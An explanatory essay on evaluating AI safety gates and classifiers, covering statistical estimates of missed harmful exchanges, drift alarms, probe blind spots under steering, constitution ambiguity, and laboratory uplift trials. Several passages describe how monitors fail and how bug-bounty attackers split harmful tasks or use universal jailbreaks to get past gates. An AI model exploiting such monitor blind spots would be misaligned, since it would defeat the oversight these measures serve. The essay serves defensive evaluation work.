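Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and making a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of all the fish they caught the first time. This is called capture–recapture, and the same calculation works with two detectors of harm:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of harmful exchanges that each detector finds, and m is the number that both find. Suppose the gate flags 400 harmful exchanges, a separate language model finds 300, and 240 are on both lists. The gate caught 240 of the model's 300, or 80%, so its 400 should be 80% of the total, which makes the total 500. The gate therefore missed an estimated 100 harmful exchanges, including 40 that neither detector found.

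People have to confirm the cases on both lists, because false alarms that only one detector raises would inflate the total. The calculation also assumes the gate is equally likely to catch a harmful exchange whether or not the other detector caught it. This is doubtful, since an obvious request for a weapon is easy for both to catch and a well-disguised one is hard for both.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful exchanges, and 500 of them are too well disguised for either detector to find. Of the other 500, the gate catches 80% and the language model 60%, independently. The lists again contain 400 and 300 exchanges with 240 in common, so the estimated total is still 500. The gate has missed 600 harmful exchanges, but the estimate implies only 100. If the detectors instead specialise in different kinds of harm, their lists overlap less and the estimated total is too high.

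Detectors of different kinds may be less likely to make the same mistakes. On stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between the scores of their linear probe and a separate classifier than between the scores of two separate classifiers. But this correlation covers all the attacks, including easy ones, so it does not show how often the probe and the classifier miss the same attacks. The probe and the classifier were also trained on the same kind of data, which could lead them to miss the same attacks.

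*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an audit of real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The audit examined a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Unlike a token gate, this classifier judges conversations, but the statistical problem is the same. A language model served as a second detector, reviewing a random sample of 20,000 sessions and marking 800. The classifier had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Among the marked sessions, the classifier had therefore caught at most 85% of the real cases, and fewer if some of its 456 detections were false alarms.

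Clinicians also read 600 of the 20,000 sessions, chosen at random, to look for cases that both detectors had missed. Six of these, or 1%, contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which suggests about 200 such sessions in all. If the clinicians applied the same standard throughout, the 80 known misses would be 40% of that total. With only six cases in the sample, the true total could plausibly be as high as 430, and the known misses would then be 19% of it.

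The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in all six sessions, so the system as a whole did not fail in any of them. The paper uses the rule of three to conclude that such failures occur in at most 0.5% of sessions, but that limit is low mainly because few sessions contain a case. Among sessions that do, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

### Audits after a change in traffic

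An operator who cannot audit constantly could watch for signs that the traffic has changed. The block rate is a poor sign, because harm that passes the gate does not raise it. Sandoval and Topcu instead count how often their probes estimate that a verdict is likely to be wrong. A sustained rise sets off an alarm, and the operator then labels a sample of recent traffic and retrains the probes.

They tested this on Llama Guard 3 by adding examples from a category of harm the probes had not been trained on to a stream of ordinary examples, steadily raising their share from zero to 30%. They did this ten times for each of ten categories, and the alarm went off every time, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 examples from it had arrived. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no such examples added.

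Each audit used 300 labels, and an episode could use at most 1,500, including those for the final check. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, retraining the probes restored performance to within a set margin of its earlier level. The labels came from a language model that applied the operator's policy, so the repaired system would also miss what that model misses.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested another alarm with four safety classifiers and reported similar results. The alarm went off after the traffic changed in 91.5% of trials, and it went off on a matching, unchanged stream in 5.6%.

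These alarms are designed for large changes. A new kind of harm that makes up one exchange in 100,000 is about 10,000 times rarer than the level at which Sandoval and Topcu's alarm typically went off. An alarm that compares traffic with an earlier period also cannot detect harm that the gate has missed at a steady rate since the start, because that harm is part of the baseline.

The baseline can also become less sensitive over time. In another test, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another and added each to the baseline after a successful repair. Two of the five sequences ended when a new category set off no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so there were no labels to show whether the new category was doing any damage.

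### Problems specific to token gates

A token gate changes the text that reviewers later judge, unlike a medical test, which does not change whether the patient has the disease.

When the gate stops a response, reviewers see only the beginning, so even the gate's precision in predicting harm is uncertain. If 300 of 500 stopped responses already contain harmful text, precision could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how many of the other 200 would have become harmful. To estimate this, the operator can have the model complete each stopped response several times, without showing the user, and record how often the result is harmful. This is unnecessary in a shadow deployment because the responses are already complete.

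However, people behave differently in a shadow deployment, where the gate does not act. Someone who gets a harmful answer may ask five follow-up questions, and the system may flag all six exchanges. A live gate would have stopped the first answer, and the person might then have left or tried 20 rewordings. The numbers of flags and misses could both change once the gate is live, so auditing shadow traffic cannot replace auditing live traffic.

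Steering can also hide misses from a probe that reads the model's activations. If the probe's raw score is wᵀh + b and the gate changes the activations from h to h + αv, the new score is

wᵀ(h + αv) + b = wᵀh + b + α·wᵀv

The last term depends only on the steering. If v points towards what the probe classifies as harmless, the score falls even if the model still writes the same harmful text. An audit that samples by this score would tend to skip the responses where steering failed. The operator can avoid this by running the finished text through an unsteered copy of the model and using the scores from that copy.

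In a two-stage system, the larger classifier scores only the exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 80% of harmful exchanges and the classifier flags 95% of those, the system catches 76% of harmful exchanges. An operator who tests the classifier only on escalated exchanges would measure a catch rate of 95%, another example of verification bias.

The operator could measure some of this loss by sending a random 1% of the unescalated exchanges to the larger classifier. At the rates in the shadow deployment, that would be 9,450 exchanges per million and would increase the larger classifier's work by about 17%. If the classifier flagged one in 1,000 of them, people would have nine or ten to check, and each confirmed miss would represent about 100 among all unescalated exchanges. This method would not count harm that the larger classifier also misses.

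Some harmful responses may not produce a high score at any token, because the harm is spread over many mild-looking passages. He and colleagues note that evidence of harm can appear in separate parts of an exchange, such as a request and a later elaboration. When they trained their probe to give even scores across harmful exchanges as well as harmless ones, it detected less harm. During use, the probe smooths its scores with a running average that gives a weight of 0.1 to the newest value and 0.9 to the previous average. After 44 more tokens, less than 1% of a value's original contribution remains, and their exchanges about weapons averaged around 3,000 tokens. The running average therefore does not add up distant pieces of evidence, although the probe can still respond to earlier text because the activations at each token partly reflect what came before.

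An audit can also easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose one response has a single token that scores 0.6 and scores near zero elsewhere, while another has 300 tokens that score 0.2. Sampling by the highest score would favour the first response, and sampling by the average would favour the second. Reviewers also need to read the whole exchange, since a highlighted passage may look harmless by itself.

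### Privacy and expertise

Reading any exchange intrudes on someone's privacy, but the operator has a specific reason to read a flagged exchange and none to read one picked at random. To find three misses at a rate of one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 exchanges. Nearly all would be harmless, and some would include medical, legal or family matters.

Asking for permission would reduce the intrusion but could bias the result. Suppose half of ordinary users agree to let people read their conversations, but only 5% of those seeking harmful information do. The audit would then find about a tenth of the true rate of harm. This violates the assumption behind the Begg–Greenes correction, because the chance that an exchange is verified depends on whether it is harmful. If the operator deletes some customers' conversations immediately, those exchanges cannot be sampled, and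 the Horvitz–Thompson estimate applies only to the others.

Removing names and other identifying details before review could protect people without leaving out their exchanges. It could also remove evidence, since a misspelt chemical name or a supplier's address may be what makes an exchange harmful. An operator could test this by having a few authorised reviewers judge the same exchanges with and without the details.

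Expert time is another limit. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* describes Waymo's tiers of reviewers. The first tier dismisses clear false alarms and sends everything else to people with more expertise. In an audit of 300,000 exchanges, generalists might pass 1% to specialists in chemistry or biology. At 15 minutes each, those 3,000 exchanges would take the specialists 750 hours, in addition to the generalists' 10,000 hours.

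The Waymo paper assumes that its human labels are perfect, but generalists reading about weapons would be less reliable. If they dismissed one of the three harmful exchanges, the specialists would never see it. To find out how often this happened, the specialists would have to read a random sample of the 297,000 exchanges that the generalists cleared. If only one of those exchanges were harmful, a sample of half of them would still have a 50% chance of missing it.

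## From a broken principle to harm in the world

A gate could detect every breach of its constitution and still prevent little harm. Suppose that 400 of a million exchanges break the constitution, and that ten of the million give real help to someone who goes on to hurt people. Six of those ten break the constitution and four do not. A gate that flagged exactly the 400 breaches would have no misses or false positives when measured against the constitution. But it would let through four of the ten exchanges that helped someone hurt people (40%), and only six of the 400 it stopped (1.5%) would have given such help.

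### Breaches without harm, and harm without a breach

The chemical-weapons constitution restricts instructions for producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, regardless of who asks for them or whether the instructions work. An answer can therefore break the constitution without leading to harm. The person asking may be a toxicologist who already knows the procedure or a novelist who will never use it, or the procedure may not work.

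An output can cause harm without breaching the constitution if its topic isn't covered, as with phishing scams, which the chemical-weapons constitution permits. A second constitution could cover those, but a list of topics can't easily deal with answers that are harmless separately but harmful together. A burglar might ask when a street is quiet, how a common lock works and where to hire a van. A rule against any of these answers would mostly block legitimate users, such as locksmiths and people moving house. Reading the whole conversation helps only if the burglar asks all three questions in the same conversation. Some participants in Sharma and colleagues' bug bounty split harmful tasks into parts that looked innocent.

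### Two careful readings of one rule

Readers can also disagree about what counts as a breach. The chemical-weapons constitution restricts data on how to access chemical laboratories but permits accessing a college laboratory. A student might ask how to get into the college chemistry laboratory at the weekend. One careful reader would apply the permission because it fits the case more closely, and another would apply the restriction because the constitution is about chemical weapons.

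*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) measured this kind of disagreement. Five open language models judged whether WildChat conversations complied with 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, each turned into a rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was over 85% for two rules, one of which requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

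It takes only one dissenter among five models for a conversation to count as a disagreement. If each model departed from the usual reading at random in 13% of cases, about half of the conversations would show some disagreement. For 85% of conversations to show it, each model would have to depart from that reading in about a third of cases, which is hard to explain as random error. But these rules describe character in broad terms, and a constitution that names chemicals and activities should leave less room for interpretation.

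Courts handle such disputes with agreed methods of interpretation. A narrow reading keeps to the wording of a rule, and a broad one follows its purpose. When given no method, all five models tended towards broad readings, though not for every rule. For the five most disputed rules, He, Nadeem and colleagues then tried 12 methods in turn, telling all the models to use the same one each time. Using the same method usually reduced disagreement, but only a few of the methods helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

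The wording of a principle matters even when its meaning hardly changes. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model choose between pairs of responses according to a principle, and compared its choices with people's. Positive principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, matched people's preferences better than negative ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable". However, models trained on a constitution followed the negative principles better. A developer who rewords a principle positively could therefore improve the labels but make the principle harder for a model to follow.

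Whether a text's label is correct therefore depends on the constitution and on how people read it. If the narrow and broad readings conflict on 2% of texts, a classifier that follows the broad reading perfectly has a 2% error rate under the narrow one. When labellers use both readings, training pushes the score towards the share of them who would call the text a breach. A score of 0.6 could then reflect the classifier's uncertainty about a clear rule, or it could accurately reflect a six-to-four split among readers. More training data could reduce the uncertainty but would not resolve the disagreement.

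Developers can choose one reading of the principle, and labellers should then agree more often. But this agreement doesn't make their labels a better guide to harm. If everyone adopts a narrow reading that leaves out a dangerous case, they will agree that the case is harmless.

### A project of N steps

Sharma and colleagues connect blocked text to real outcomes with a simple model. A harmful project has N steps, and the attacker must complete all of them. With a detailed answer from the language model, a step succeeds 95% of the time, and with a partial answer 50% of the time. Without a gate, every answer is detailed. With the gate, the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one, so the chance of completing a step is

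0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing the project is 0.95ᴺ without the gate and 0.77ᴺ with it.

| Steps | Success without the gate | Success with the gate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.54% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps. The average reduction in the table is lower because it includes the few lucky attackers who get detailed answers at nearly every step.

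The 60% comes from the most successful red-teamer in the bug bounty, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues consider this generous to attackers, since it describes the best of more than 100 participants, all of whom had feedback on their answers. They acknowledge that real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. Changing those assumptions greatly changes the result, even if the 60% and 40% stay the same.

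The 36,000-fold reduction assumes, first, that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that 60% of attackers have a method that gets a detailed answer at every step, and the other 40% get only partial answers throughout. The chance of completing 50 steps is then 0.6 × 0.95⁵⁰ + 0.4 × 0.50⁵⁰, or 4.6%, and the gate reduces success only 1.7-fold. A method that works at every step is a universal jailbreak, so the 36,000-fold figure assumes that attackers don't have one.

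In the model, attackers also get only one attempt at each step. If they could notice a failure and try each step up to three times using the same answer, the chance of completing 50 steps would be 99% without the gate and 7.7% with it, a 13-fold reduction.

Unequal difficulty can weaken or strengthen the gate. If 45 of the 50 steps are ordinary work that anyone could look up, the gate affects only five and reduces the project's chance of success 2.9-fold. But a single step may be nearly impossible without the right answer. Sharma and colleagues assume a 5% chance of success when the model gives no useful detail. Withholding the answer to just one such step would lower the chance of success at that step from 95% to 5%, and the whole project's chances 19-fold. Red-teamers found some questions much harder to get answered than others, so the gate's value depends on whether an attacker needs the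 answers that are hardest to get.

### A trial in a laboratory

The N-step model assumes that detailed answers let a novice succeed. Language models do well on written tests. In an account published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, a trial author notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help people with real laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy,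 which together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may still have helped a little. People who had them got further through most of the procedures. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain that difference. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

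This limits what a gate can be shown to prevent. Let s_open be the share of people who succeed with an ungated model, s_gate the share with a gated one, and s_net the share with the internet alone. The gate prevents s_open − s_gate. If even a perfect gate leaves people as well off as they would be with the internet, then

most the gate can prevent = s_open − s_net

In the trial, novices with the models succeeded 1.4 percentage points less often than the internet group, so there was no measured benefit for a gate to remove, but the uncertainty is large. If we take the internet group's 6.6% success rate as exact, the upper end of the interval would put success with the models at about 17%. In that case, a perfect gate could have stopped about 11 in every 100 novices from succeeding.

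The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a 1.4-fold rise from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 1,500 people in each group, about 20 times as many as took part.

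In the N-step model, someone with no useful answers has a 5% chance of completing each step, so they would complete three steps about once in 8,000 attempts. In the internet group, five of 76 people completed three much larger tasks without a language model. They had a fully equipped laboratory and their tasks were legal, which might not be true for a weapon-maker, but their success suggests that people who lose access to a language model can still have more than a 5% chance at each step.

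### Why the result may not hold for later models

The models may have failed to help partly because they gave bad advice. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having requested the right DNA fragments, and only 12 of them completed the assembly task. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments, and only 29 used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their final attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56, so mistakes at the bench explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

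Choosing fragments is a problem a language model can solve in text. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several mistakes the 2025 models made. Better advice might not have doubled the number of successes, since people who used the wrong fragments might have failed at the lab work anyway. Still, the trial is weak evidence about models that give correct advice, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

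Language models already help novices a lot with biology tasks that need only a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models outperformed those with the internet alone, despite the models' safeguards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate. Comparing this result with the laboratory trial, it suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

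### Expert text and better plans

A plan is a step between a harmful answer and a completed weapon, and researchers can study it without anyone carrying it out. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for imagined chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some used it to revise a plan they had already written. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

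Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in all four areas, in a share of cases that ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. A test that graded only the text would have flagged all four areas, but the model materially improved plans only in the radiological one. It may still have helped in the other three, because the standard for improvement was demanding. The same measure had to rise by at least 10% of its range, and by more than chance would explain, for both new and revised plans.

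In the chemical area, the model improved the operational parts of revised plans but not the technical parts. The operational scores covered things like avoiding the police, which a constitution focused on chemistry could easily leave out.

Amazon, where most of the researchers worked, then added training against the radiological weakness and updated its content moderation. When retested, the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. This result comes closer to showing that safeguards reduce what people can do than a count of blocked answers does. But the retest doesn't separate the effect of the moderation from that of the training, and a model that falls below a threshold can still help people do harm.

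### The case for measuring text, and its limits

Gupta and colleagues rule out having anyone act on the plans, so no experiment can follow harmful text through to an attack. Waiting for real attacks would also tell us little, because they are rare. Suppose a gate halved the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1%. The chance of 50 years without an attack would be 61% with the gate and 36% without it, so even 50 years without one would be weak evidence that the gate worked.

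Harmful text, by contrast, appears in exchanges that an operator can inspect. It also appears before anyone has bought materials or entered a laboratory, so a developer can fix a weakness before it leads to harm. And if a person can't cause the harm without the text, withholding it is enough to stop them.

The amount of harmful text still doesn't measure harm in the world. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a hypothetical fivefold improvement in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it implies they expected other obstacles to remain.

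A gate on one model prevents little harm if people can get the same help from another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the company Reflection tested whether its own model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but the sample was small and had a significant outlier, and the trial included no laboratory test. The comparison alone cannot establish that conclusion, because both models could help equally.

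Evaluators can make counts of harmful text more informative by testing with questions that an attacker would need answered, as Sharma and colleagues recommend. Experts could also record whether each answer the gate withholds is correct, and whether a novice could have found it with a search engine. A gate that withheld only wrong or easily found answers would then get almost no credit, however many it stopped.
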